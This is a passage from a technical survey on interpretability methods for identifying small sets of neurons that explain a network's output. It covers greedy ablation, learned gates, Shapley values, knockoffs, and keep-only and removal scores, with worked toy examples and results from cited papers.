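For the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, $\log N$ is about 19 tests and $N^2$ is about 210 billion. Binary search needs only a logarithmic number of tests because it ablates large blocks of the list at once and halves the range until it reaches a neuron whose removal changes the network from passing to failing.

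Checking single removals is not enough. In the set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, removing any one component stops the set from reproducing the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which computes the output alone. The sets $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ share no components, yet each reproduces the output on every possible input.

One pass of greedy removal produces a subset-minimal set if adding neurons can never turn a pass into a fail. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this, because adding back a neuron that opposes the answer can make a passing set fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the guarantee holds for a stricter test that requires agreement over whole continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values. To approach the smallest set, they look for small groups of neurons whose removal makes every set fail. A passing set must contain at least one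 neuron from each group, so the smallest set that includes a neuron from every group is the smallest that can pass. Finding it is NP-complete, meaning that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, but existing solvers can often find it in practice.

They also tested whether ordinary greedy sets hold up on inputs other than those used to find them. They found sets in small image networks, then used a program that proves properties of networks to check whether each set stayed within tolerance under all slight changes to the input. This was true of 46.5 percent of the sets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 9.5 percent on TaxiNet, another image collection. When they ran the proof program inside the greedy loop, every set passed, and the average CIFAR-10 set grew only from 16.5 filters to 19.2. But the time per set rose from a quarter of a second to about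 50 minutes, and such proofs are not yet feasible for large models.

### The pruning objective and learned gates

Greedy removal is one way of attacking a more general problem, which comes from work on making networks smaller. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every neuron to keep and a 0 for every neuron to ablate. The pruning objective is

$$\min_{m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x),\, M(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

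Here $m \odot a$ multiplies each activation by its mask value, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the output has changed, and $\|m\|_0$ counts the neurons kept, which may not exceed $\kappa$. Lowering $\kappa$ as far as possible without changing the output gives the smallest set of neurons that preserves it.

A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient to follow. Wang, Su and colleagues got around this in 2018, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, by giving every filter an adjustable multiplier, or gate. (These gates are additions for the experiment and have nothing to do with the gates inside SwiGLU neurons.) Their method, distillation guided routing, adjusts the gates $\lambda$ separately for each image to minimise

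$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x; \lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities of the original and gated networks. The second penalises every gate above zero. All gates start at 1, and the method takes 30 gradient steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. With the paper's settings, a gate that makes no difference to the prediction falls from 1 to 0 in just under 30 steps, while the first term pushes a gate that the prediction depends on back up. Among the steps that left the top prediction unchanged, the method keeps the gate values from the one with the lowest loss.

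On VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, this kept 13.5 percent of the filters on average. Greedily removing the filters with the smallest weights or activations until the prediction changed left 89 percent. Wang and colleagues then zeroed the selected filters in the original network. Zeroing the top 1 percent of each set, or 0.13 percent of all filters, lowered accuracy by about 34 percentage points, and zeroing the whole set lowered it to nearly zero.

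These sets therefore mattered to the predictions. But the gated network is not quite a subnetwork of the original, because a gate can end up at any value from 0 to 10, making some surviving filters weaker and others stronger. Wang and colleagues deliberately allowed gates above 1 to make up for the signal lost elsewhere.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a neuron's average effect over all the combinations of other neurons it could join. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) worked out how to estimate it for a large image network in *Neuron Shapley*. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the neurons in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of neuron $i$, out of $N$, is

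$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

This is the same as adding the neurons one at a time, recording how much $V$ rises when neuron $i$ is added, and averaging over all orders. For the two interchangeable neurons, the first one added raises $V$ by 10 and the second adds nothing, so each has a value of 5. When M needs both neurons, only the second one added raises $V$, and each again has a value of 5. The values add up to 10 in both cases, whereas one-at-a-time ablation gave totals of 0 and 20.

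The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the whole performance that has these three properties: a neuron that never changes $V$ gets zero, two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get the same value, and a neuron's values for separate performance measures add up to its value for their sum. Calculating it exactly requires a sum over every subset of the other neurons, which is impractical for Inception-v3, the network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, because it has 17,216 filters.

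They therefore estimated the values by sampling. In each run, they removed the filters one by one in a random order and recorded each drop in accuracy. Removing a random tenth of the filters ruins this network's accuracy, so they stopped each run once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining effects as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, this last step cut the number of samples to 8.7 percent of what plain sampling needed. The full run on Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines. The paper reports about 45 million forward passes, but 3,000 orders with at most 1,500 removals each come to at most 4.5 million, each on a batch of 128 images.

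Removing just the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent on images that played no part in the selection, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to find filters that lowered accuracy. In a smaller network that classifies faces by gender, they zeroed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces, and accuracy on the faces of Black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.

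In these experiments $V$ was accuracy over many images, so a filter with a high value is important to the network's overall accuracy. Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where filters respond to simple features such as colour and stripes. Explaining one prediction would mean using M on that input as $V$ and repeating the sampling for every new input.

### Statistical selection with knockoffs

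Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, used ablation only to test neurons they had already selected by another method. They ran a network on many inputs of one class and recorded the activations in a layer. They then looked for the smallest set of neurons in that layer whose activations, once known, leave the other neurons with no further information about the output. A selectivity score would count a neuron that fires along with a useful one, but this criterion excludes it because it adds no information once the useful neuron's activation is known.

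Finding the best set is again infeasible in general. Vu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard by showing that a solution would also solve the older hard problem of finding the fewest features such that any two examples with different labels differ on at least one of them.

Their approximation uses knockoffs, a technique from statistics. For each neuron, a program generates an artificial decoy. The decoy is correlated with the other neurons just as the real one is, but it holds no information about the output beyond what the real activations already provide. The program scores the neuron and its decoy on how useful they are for predicting the output, and the higher score wins. A useless neuron is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of decoys that win by a margin $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless neurons have won by the same margin. Let $B(t)$ be the number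 of neurons that beat their decoys by at least $t$, and $D(t)$ the number of decoys that beat their neurons by at least $t$. The method finds the smallest margin $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + D(t)}{B(t)} \le q$$

and selects every neuron that won by at least that margin. The left side estimates the share of false selections, and $q$ is the share that the researcher tolerates. (The formula in the paper lacks a minus sign that the numerator needs.) If 40 neurons beat their decoys by at least $t$ and 3 decoys beat their neurons by as much, the estimate is 4/40, or 10 percent.

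Without a graphics processor, one run took 2 to 3 seconds per layer on a small digit-recognition network and 17 to 26 seconds on a version of VGG. The selected neurons varied between runs, so Vu and colleagues used 50 runs. They also added noise to a layer while protecting the selected neurons. In most of these tests, accuracy stayed higher than when they protected neurons chosen by gradient methods.

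The guarantee only limits the expected share of wrong neurons in the set and doesn't cover neurons the method missed. Vu and colleagues also had to relax it for larger networks, requiring 90 to 98 percent of the selected neurons to be correct in the digit network but only 60 percent in Inception-v3. If two neurons have nearly identical activations, each adds almost no information once the other is known, so the method can't determine from the data which one belongs in the set. The usual solution is to group such redundant neurons and use one to represent the group.

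### A set that reproduces the output without explaining it

Greedy removal and learned gates both search for a set of neurons that preserves the output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that a set can preserve the output and still have little to do with how the network reached its prediction.

The problem is that ablation can change the activations of the neurons that remain. Many neurons in a ReLU network are silent on any given input, meaning their activation is exactly zero. Some are silent only because active neurons in earlier layers inhibit them, so removing those earlier neurons can make the silent ones active.

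A made-up network of three neurons shows the effect. On some input, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1.5. The third neuron computes $a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - a_1 - a_2)$, and the output is $M = a_1 + a_2 + 1.5\,a_3$. In the intact network, $a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so $M$ is 3 and comes entirely from $a_1$ and $a_2$. If a researcher ablates both of them, $a_3$ rises to 2 and $M$ is again 3. Keeping only $a_1$ or only $a_2$ gives 1.5, so the smallest set that preserves the output when all other neurons are ablated is $a_3$ alone. Yet $a_3$ contributed nothing to the original prediction. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ ablated, its activation comes from the constant 2 and is the same for any input.

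To find out whether this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm designed to make it happen. At each step, the algorithm computes $|a_j\, \partial M/\partial a_j|$ for every neuron and removes the neurons with the lowest scores, except those that score exactly zero. It then recomputes the scores and repeats until only the desired number of neurons is left. Silent neurons always score zero, so an ordinary greedy algorithm would remove them first. This one keeps them and removes active neurons until some of the silent ones switch on and take over.

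They ran the method on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, keeping 10 percent of the neurons (90 percent sparsity). About 69 percent of the neurons it kept had been inactive on the original image.

That figure shows what the pruning objective permits, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary methods fail, because nobody would use this algorithm to explain anything. The result for distillation guided routing, which people did use, is more informative. When the gates started at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' work, about 8 percent of the selected neurons had originally been silent. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the selected sets differed much more from the originally active neurons. This is probably because random gates disturb the whole network at the first step, whereas gates at 1 leave it intact and the gates of silent neurons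 then decay. Wang and colleagues had not discussed the starting value, but according to Khakzar and colleagues it explains why Wang's sets looked meaningful.

A neuron with zero activation counts as irrelevant because its Shapley value is also zero, as Khakzar and colleagues prove in a lemma. Here ablation means setting an activation to zero, and the coalitions consist of neurons in the same layer. The next layer receives a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so ablating a neuron whose activation is already zero leaves that sum unchanged, whichever other neurons are present. The neuron therefore has no effect in any coalition, and its Shapley value, the average of those effects, is zero.

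Khakzar and colleagues also used feature visualisation to see what the selected sets respond to. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to make the network's response as large as possible, here with the network restricted to each selected set at 98 percent sparsity. For a photograph of figs, sets chosen by contribution produced images of figs. Sets from the pruning objective produced something like noise, except for those from gates started at 1. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye when they selected by contribution and to feathers when they used gates started at 1. The top neurons from the other pruning methods responded to nothing relevant. These pictures fit the argument, but there are only a few, and a person has to judge what they show. They are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness,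 so the counts of silent neurons are stronger evidence.

The remedy is to select neurons by their contribution to the original output. Khakzar and colleagues measured this contribution with either $|a_j\, \partial M/\partial a_j|$ or integrated gradients, computed in 50 steps from a zero baseline. They ranked all the network's neurons together and kept the top ones. A neuron with zero activation scores zero on both measures, so any cut-off above zero excludes it.

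This keeps silent neurons out of the selected set, but it doesn't ensure that the set reproduces the output. For their further analysis, Khakzar and colleagues froze the remaining neurons at their original activations instead of ablating them, so that none could switch on. They then used the gradient through the selected neurons to score the image's pixels. These scores did better in several standard tests than the same measures applied directly to pixels. The tests covered only sets selected by contribution, so they don't show how badly the pruned sets would have done.

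### When zero does not mean absent

The argument assumes that a zero activation means a feature is absent. This is reasonable for a ReLU neuron that detects a feature, such as fur, and outputs zero when there is none. Even then, the argument holds only relative to a zero baseline, because a score with a counterfactual baseline can assign importance to a neuron whose activation is zero.

The lemma also depends on how removal is defined. Ghorbani and Zou replaced a removed filter's output with its average over many images, so removing a silent filter raises its output to that average, which can change the network's output. Their coalitions also spanned all layers, so a filter that was silent in the intact network could become active, and affect the output, in a coalition that lacked the filters suppressing it. A silent filter can therefore have a Shapley value well above or below zero in their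 method without contradicting the lemma.

The argument is weakest for gated transformer neurons. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so the lemma is still true but applies to hardly any neurons. Ablating earlier neurons can also flip the activation's sign, for example from negative to positive, so that the neuron adds its output vector instead of subtracting it. This distorts the computation at least as much as a silent neuron switching on, but a count of silent neurons would miss it.

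The more general concern that ablation changes the activations of the remaining neurons still applies. The network may then give the same output for reasons that did not apply before the ablation.

### Preserving the activations as well as the output

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and Mcmillan (2025) proposed making this a requirement. They call an explanation externally faithful if removing what it marks as important changes the output as it should, and internally faithful if the computation inside the network stays the same during the test. In practice, they approximate the internal check by comparing each layer's activations before and after the removal.

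Their experiments select pixels, not neurons. They replaced part of an image with a single colour and searched for the pixels that, when kept, left the network most confident in its answer. The insertion score is the network's average confidence as the pixels are gradually restored. Optimising for this score alone gave the highest score of any method they tried, 0.729 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. But the activations in the last feature layer moved far from their original values (mean squared error 3.619).

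They then constrained the search. In one version, they set to zero any part of the gradient that would activate a neuron that had been inactive on the original image. The insertion score fell to 0.566, still well above the best existing method's 0.487, and the error in the activations fell to 0.629.

A sharper test used an all-black image, which contains nothing to recognise, so a sound method should mark no pixels as evidence for a class. The unconstrained search marked pixels in 93 to 98 percent of trials, depending on the network. The version that kept silent neurons silent marked pixels in at most 0.4 percent. Another version, which only prevented active neurons from weakening, failed about as often as the unconstrained search in VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. There, the false explanations seem to have depended on switching on silent neurons, the same fault Khakzar and colleagues had found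 in pruned sets. In two networks with branching connections, however, protecting the active neurons was enough.

Zhang and Mcmillan present preserved activations as a proxy, and their method so far covers only convolutional networks with ReLU-like neurons. It also needs some adapting for sets of neurons, because ablating everything outside a set changes most activations by design, so only the neurons inside the set can reasonably be expected to keep theirs. Comparing those neurons' activations before and after the ablation takes no extra runs. The comparison also works for gated neurons, because it detects both changes of sign and neurons switching on.

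The unconstrained search had another weakness that a purely external test could detect. On ImageNet, it had the worst deletion scores of all the methods compared, meaning that the network stayed relatively confident after the search's highest-ranked pixels were removed. The same weakness appears in the three-neuron network, where keeping only $a_3$ reproduces the output exactly, but ablating $a_3$ in the intact network leaves M at 3.

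## Testing a set by removing it and by keeping nothing else

Someone who tested $a_3$ only by keeping it and ablating the other neurons would have concluded that it explains the three-neuron network's output. Researchers therefore usually run two tests on a set $S$, whichever selector produced it. They ablate everything outside $S$ in one run and $S$ itself in another.

### The keep-only score and the removal score

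Each experiment gives a value of M, which researchers rescale so that they can compare different tasks and models:

$$\text{keep-only}(S) = \frac{M(S\text{ only}) - M(\text{none})}{M(\text{full}) - M(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{removal}(S) = \frac{M(\text{all but }S) - M(\text{none})}{M(\text{full}) - M(\text{none})}$$

The candidates are the neurons the selector could have chosen, such as all the MLP neurons in a model. $M(S\text{ only})$ is the value of $M$ after ablating every candidate outside $S$, and $M(\text{all but }S)$ is the value after ablating $S$. $M(\text{none})$ is the value after ablating every candidate, and $M(\text{full})$ is the value in the intact network.

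An ideal set has a keep-only score of 1 and a removal score of 0. Suppose M is 5 in the intact network and 1 with all the candidates ablated. If M is 4.6 with only $S$ intact and 1.4 with only $S$ ablated, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The scores subtract $M(\text{none})$ because attention and other parts of the network may favour the answer even with all the candidates ablated. Without the subtraction, an empty set would have a keep-only score of 0.2 in this example.

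Names for the two scores vary, but Arora and colleagues and many other papers call them faithfulness and completeness. For the removal test, some papers report the share of M that is lost instead of the share that survives, so a value of 0.9 can be very good or very bad depending on the paper. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call the lost share "kill", which equals 1 minus the removal score. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also reports 1 minus completeness, so that higher is better in every column.

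A keep-only score near 1 means that $S$ can support the behaviour, given whatever else the researcher left running. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on $S$, because other components may take over when $S$ is removed. The removal score measures that dependence. But a removal score near 0 may only mean that $S$ contains general-purpose neurons, in which case ablating $S$ would also harm performance on many other tasks.

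Averaging can also make a set look better than it is. Arora and colleagues average M over all the test inputs before dividing. Suppose M is 4 on each of two inputs in the intact network, and 0 with the candidates ablated. A set that gives 8 on one input and 0 on the other gets a perfect keep-only score, although it is off by 4 on both. One measure in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking the absolute difference between the set and the model on each input before averaging.

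The removal score of $S$ is also the keep-only score of everything outside $S$. If the contributions of $S$ and the rest simply add, the removal and keep-only scores of $S$ sum to 1, and the second experiment adds no information. A sum above 1 means that $S$ and the rest overlap, so each can partly replace the other. A sum below 1 means that part of the prediction depends on having both.

### A network small enough to check by hand

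Suppose five neurons determine the metric as follows:

$$M = 0\cdot A + 3B + 2\min(1,\, C + D) - E$$

On some input, $A = 10$, $B = 1$, $C = 1$, $D = 1$ and $E = 2$, so $M = 0 + 3 + 2 - 2 = 3$. With all five at zero, $M$ is 0. $A$ fires strongly but has no effect on $M$. $B$, $C$ and $D$ support the answer, and $E$ opposes it. Either $C$ or $D$ alone is enough to supply their full contribution of 2.

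| Set | A way of arriving at it | M, only the set intact | M, only the set ablated | Keep-only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, E} | The two strongest activations | −2 | 5 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| {B} | The largest drop in M when ablated alone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B, E} | The two largest changes in M, up or down | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| {B, C, D} | All positive integrated gradients scores | 5 | −2 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
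| {B, C, E} | Greedy removal that tries $A$ and $D$ first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| {B, C, D, E} | All nonzero integrated gradients scores | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two strongest activations, $A$ and $E$, do worse than an empty set on both scores. Keeping only these two makes M negative, and ablating them raises M from 3 to 5.

The set $\{B\}$ gets perfect scores on both tests. When neurons are ablated one at a time, only ablating $B$ lowers M. Ablating $C$ changes nothing because $D$ still supplies the 2, and vice versa. $C$, $D$ and $E$ all act on this input, but they don't affect either score because the 2 that $C$ and $D$ together add cancels the 2 that $E$ subtracts. If an engineer concluded from the perfect scores that only $B$ mattered and deleted $E$ to save space, M would rise to 5.

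*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions like the one between $C$ and $D$ also distort single ablations in language models. These interactions can hide a component's importance or inflate it.

Activation times gradient doesn't give $C$ and $D$ any credit either. Their sum is 2, and $\min(1, C + D)$ is flat above 1, so both have a gradient of zero. $B$ scores 3 and $E$ scores −2, for a total of 1, which is less than M. Integrated gradients gives $C$ and $D$ credit if the path raises all five activations from zero together. $C + D$ reaches 1 halfway along this path, so each of the two has a slope of 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, and scores 1. The scores are 3 for $B$, 1 for $C$, 1 for $D$ and −2 for $E$, which add up to 3. A path that moves only $C$, with $D$ held at 1, would give $C$ a score of zero.

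Even when the scores are good, keeping only the neurons with positive scores can produce a bad set. Here it gives $\{B, C, D\}$, which has a keep-only score of 1.67 because it leaves out the neuron that opposes the answer. Overshoot like this is common in real models. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a set as faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent of M, and reports values above 100 percent unchanged. The set $\{B, C, D\}$ would pass at 167 percent, although it misrepresents the network as badly as a set that recovers only a third of M.

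### Backups and neurons that need each other

$\{B, C, E\}$ has a perfect keep-only score, but ablating it leaves M at 2 because $D$ can stand in for $C$. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern more generally by treating a network's components as joined by logic gates. Components in an OR gate can replace one another, as $C$ and $D$ do. Components in an AND gate have an effect only together. Components in an ADDER gate each contribute a share of the effect.

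Let M be 1 if neurons $p$ and $q$ both fire, plus 1 if at least one of neurons $r$ and $t$ fires. When all four fire, M is 2. The set $\{p, q, r\}$ has a keep-only score of 1, so a search that rewards small sets favors leaving out $t$. But the set's removal score is only 0.5, because $t$ still adds 1 to M. The set $\{p, r, t\}$ has the opposite problem. Ablating it brings M to 0, since $q$ adds nothing without $p$, but its keep-only score is 0.5.

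Chen and colleagues prove the general version for the connections between components. The smallest set with the best keep-only score contains every member of the AND and ADDER gates but only one member of each OR gate. For the best removal score, the roles of AND and OR are swapped. Optimising one score while keeping the set small therefore tends to miss neurons that can be found only with the other score. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions that the model needed together.

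### Removing neurons in order

The scores depend on the size of the set, so researchers often test a whole ranking of neurons. They remove neurons from least to most important, recording M as they go, then start again and remove them in the opposite order. For each $k$, M gives the keep-only score of the top $k$ neurons when only those neurons remain in the first pass, and their removal score when they have just been removed in the second.

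If the ranking is good, removing the least important neurons first should degrade M only late in the process, while removing the most important first should degrade it early. Arora and colleagues plotted both scores against set size for Llama-3.1-8B on their four subject-verb agreement tasks. When they ranked neurons by RelP, both scores were nearly perfect at about 200 neurons.

The curves needn't be smooth or move in one direction. Ranking the five neurons by the size of their integrated gradients scores gives the order $B$, $E$, $C$, $D$, $A$. As the set grows from one neuron to five, the keep-only score goes 1, 0.33, 1, 1, 1 and the removal score goes 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0, 0. Testing only the top two neurons would have led us to reject a reasonable ranking.

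Eswar and colleagues turn the two curves into a single number. They zero rows of a language model's weight matrices, where each row produces one output of a layer, and measure perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Their validity gap is the perplexity after removing the most important rows minus the perplexity after removing the same number of the least important rows. The subtraction should cancel any harm that comes from zeroing that many rows, regardless of which ones. A random ranking has a gap that is near zero or negative.

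The two curves also have to be read separately, because perplexity has no upper limit and the subtraction can conceal a failure. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by mean activation and zeroed 30 percent. Zeroing the rows ranked least important raised perplexity to about 140,000, which means the model was ruined, yet the gap was about 790,000, large enough to look like a success.

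Other summaries use the area under a curve. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, compares three of these for keep-only curves. The plain area rewards scores above the ideal value of 1, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises them. Both give the step from 1 to 2 percent of the components the same weight as the step from 50 to 51 percent, although almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour by 50 percent. The third summary, which the paper introduces, caps the score at 1 and spaces the set sizes logarithmically, so small sets count for more.

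The choice of summary can change which ranking scores higher. The paper tested two rankings of the attention heads of Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. The first recovered the behaviour from the smallest sets onward, while the second stayed at zero until about 1 percent of the components were intact, then overshot. The plain area under the curve favoured the second ranking, 1.01 to 0.94, and the paper's own logarithmic summary favoured the first, 0.76 to 0.59. The logarithmic summary is more relevant when the purpose is to find a small set, but its cap hides overshoot, so the curve should be shown with it.

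### Random sets as a yardstick

Ablating any neurons may do some harm, so a drop in $M$ means little unless we compare it with the drop from ablating a random set of the same size. A matched random control is a random set with as many neurons as $S$ in each layer. We match the layers because damage spreads further from some layers than from others. If ablating $S$ does more harm than ablating a random set of the same size drawn from the whole network, the selector may only have found the layers where ablation does more harm.

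*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) compares the effects of ablating different groups of neurons in ResNets, a family of image networks. Ablating the neurons in the selected sets lowered the relevant logits by 8.67 percentage points. Ablating random neurons lowered them by 2.35 points, and ablating an equal number from outside the sets lowered them by 1.74. The random ablations probably lowered the logits slightly more than the outside ones because they included some neurons from the selected sets.

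Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests. For each of five kinds of request, they compared the selected rows with three random sets that had the same number of rows in every layer. The model refused 76.8 percent of harmful medical requests with the selected rows zeroed, against an average of 0.3 percent with the random sets, so the result depended on which rows they removed within each layer. For hateful requests, the figures were 81.4 and 27.4 percent, but the unedited model already refused 48.8 percent of those, so the random removals had lowered refusal. Both comparisons are needed because removing the selected rows gave a refusal rate 54 points higher than the random removals did, but only about 33 points higher than the unedited model's.

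A control can also be too easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 sets of connections with 100 random sets of the same size, and each of the 75 outperformed all 100. A small random set of connections usually can't perform the task at all, so this result rules out luck but doesn't show how good the 75 sets are. Shi and colleagues had made the same distinction in 2024. They tested six circuits, including four from trained transformers. Those four were far better than random circuits, but all failed a test of whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. They also point out that the tester can make the comparison with random sets harder or easier by changing how those sets are drawn.

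### Eleven neurons that predict "eat"

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report both scores for a set small enough to read through. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can fire on any one token. They hoped this would force each neuron to specialise and so make the model good for testing interpretability methods.

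The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by how much ablating them changed this probability, then built up a set with beam search, which extends several promising sets at once and keeps the best. They stopped at 11 neurons, when the set reached a keep-only score of 0.95, meaning that it reproduced almost the whole prediction by itself. Zeroing these 11 and leaving the rest intact gave a removal score of 0.2 and lowered the probability of "eat" to about 0.19.

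The neurons are also interpretable. Some in the earliest layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others respond to a character's hunger, and those in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat". When the researchers set a hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This experiment tests whether one neuron's label is right, which neither score measures.

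Some features of the test make the scores easier to achieve. The search optimised the same probability, on the same prompt, that the scores then measured, so the 0.95 partly reflects the search's stopping rule. The scores are ratios of probabilities that don't subtract $M(\text{none})$, so whatever the model can predict without any MLP neurons counts in favour of the set. The random control is also weak. Zeroing 11 random neurons left 99.8 percent of the probability, but at most about 1 percent of a layer's neurons can fire anywhere in a ten-token prompt, so all 11 would usually be silent. Drawing the control from neurons that fire on this prompt would have been a harder test.

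Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons. Including the first prompt, 15 of the 16 sets reached a keep-only score of 0.95, at a median of 12 neurons. Only nine of those 15 also had a removal score of 0.2 or lower at that size.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a keep-only score of 0.95 | Keep-only | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
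| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| chase | 13 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| read | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone are enough to predict "mirror", but zeroing them removes only a tenth of the word's probability. The removal score for this prompt never fell to 0.2, even with 50 neurons zeroed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways that support the same word.

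Using probability as M may also contribute. The model gives "mirror" a probability of 0.999, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 6.9. Suppose two halves of the network each contributed 3.45 to that logarithm, with no duplication between them. Keeping either half alone would still give a probability of 0.97, so each half's keep-only and removal scores would both be 0.97. With a logit difference as M, both scores would be 0.5. A high removal score on a near-certain prediction is therefore weaker evidence of a backup than it looks.

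### Testing smaller and larger sets as well

The perfect scores of $\{B\}$ remain a problem, since they come from testing a single set and its complement. Stricter tests vary the set.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses a test that other researchers proposed in 2023. For every subset $K$ of the set $S$, it compares ablating $K$ in the full network with ablating $K$ when only $S$ is intact. If $S$ contains everything relevant, the two results should agree. The set $\{B, C, E\}$ fails when $K = \{C\}$. In the full network, ablating $C$ leaves M at 3 because $D$ takes over. With only $\{B, C, E\}$ intact, ablating $C$ lowers M to 1 because the set doesn't include $D$, the backup for $C$.

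A companion test finds neurons that don't belong in the set. For each neuron in $S$, the researcher looks for a group of other neurons whose ablation makes that neuron's own ablation have an effect. In $\{B, C, D, E\}$, ablating $D$ alone changes nothing, but ablating it after $C$ lowers M from 3 to 1, so $D$ belongs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* applied this test to attention heads that a language model uses for addition problems whose answers are all one too high. Every head in the set had an effect of more than 2 percent.

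Testing every subset is rarely possible. A set of 11 neurons has 2,048 subsets, and a set of 200 has about $10^{60}$. Chen and colleagues report that testing too few subsets can give unreliable results, which is why many papers ablate only the whole set at once. The subset test also fails to detect cancellation. $\{B\}$ passes because its only subsets are the empty set and $\{B\}$ itself, and both give matching results.

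*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) requires that every larger set containing $S$ also reproduce the output. The paper applies this requirement to small pieces of weight matrices, which it calls subcomponents, but the same reasoning applies to neurons. The requirement is useful because two components can cancel each other. Ablating both then leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary keep-only test treats both as unimportant. Ablating only one changes the output, so a test that restores the components in every combination will detect that both have an effect.

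$\{B\}$ fails this test because adding $C$ gives 5. $\{B, C, E\}$ passes because adding $A$, $D$ or both leaves M at 3, and $\{B, D, E\}$ also passes. Even this strict test therefore does not always identify a single set, and real models have many more alternatives than this example. The test can also pass a set that omits a backup. It passes $\{B, C, E\}$, which has a removal score of 0.67, because $D$ adds nothing while $C$ is there. Only $\{B, C, D, E\}$, with or without the idle $A$, passes both the subset test and the superset test.

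The superset requirement also ensures that adding neurons to a passing set never makes it fail, because every superset of the larger set is also a superset of the original and has therefore already passed. This meets the condition under which Hadad and colleagues guarantee that one greedy sweep finds a subset-minimal set. In the example, greedy removal ends with $\{B, D, E\}$ or $\{B, C, E\}$, depending on whether it tries removing $C$ or $D$ first.

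Bushnaq and colleagues want the requirement mainly so that explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. They imagine a decomposition with one made-up component for each training input, built to give the right output on that input. Keeping only the matching component would reproduce every training prediction, but the components would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. The superset test excludes this decomposition because the components for other inputs would interfere when restored. The requirement also means that if one set explains one prediction and another set explains a second, their union should still work for both.

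Nobody can run the full test on a real network, because there are too many sets to check. For 11 neurons in the sparse transformer, there are $2^{40{,}949}$ larger sets containing them. Bushnaq and colleagues instead restore the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in random combinations and to random degrees, and also use gradients to search for the most harmful combination. In their language model of 67 million parameters, an average of 205 subcomponents counted as important for each token, out of about 10,000 in use. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the gradient search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore badly damage the output, and a short search would have missed the worst of them.

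They don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack. An adversary can add up many tiny, accidental effects from parts that play almost no role, and a rule that counted all of these parts as important would make every explanation too long to be useful. They consider how much robustness to require an open question. They suggest starting with the ablations and edits that someone intends to make, and checking that the explanation holds under those.

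## Choosing what replaces a removed neuron

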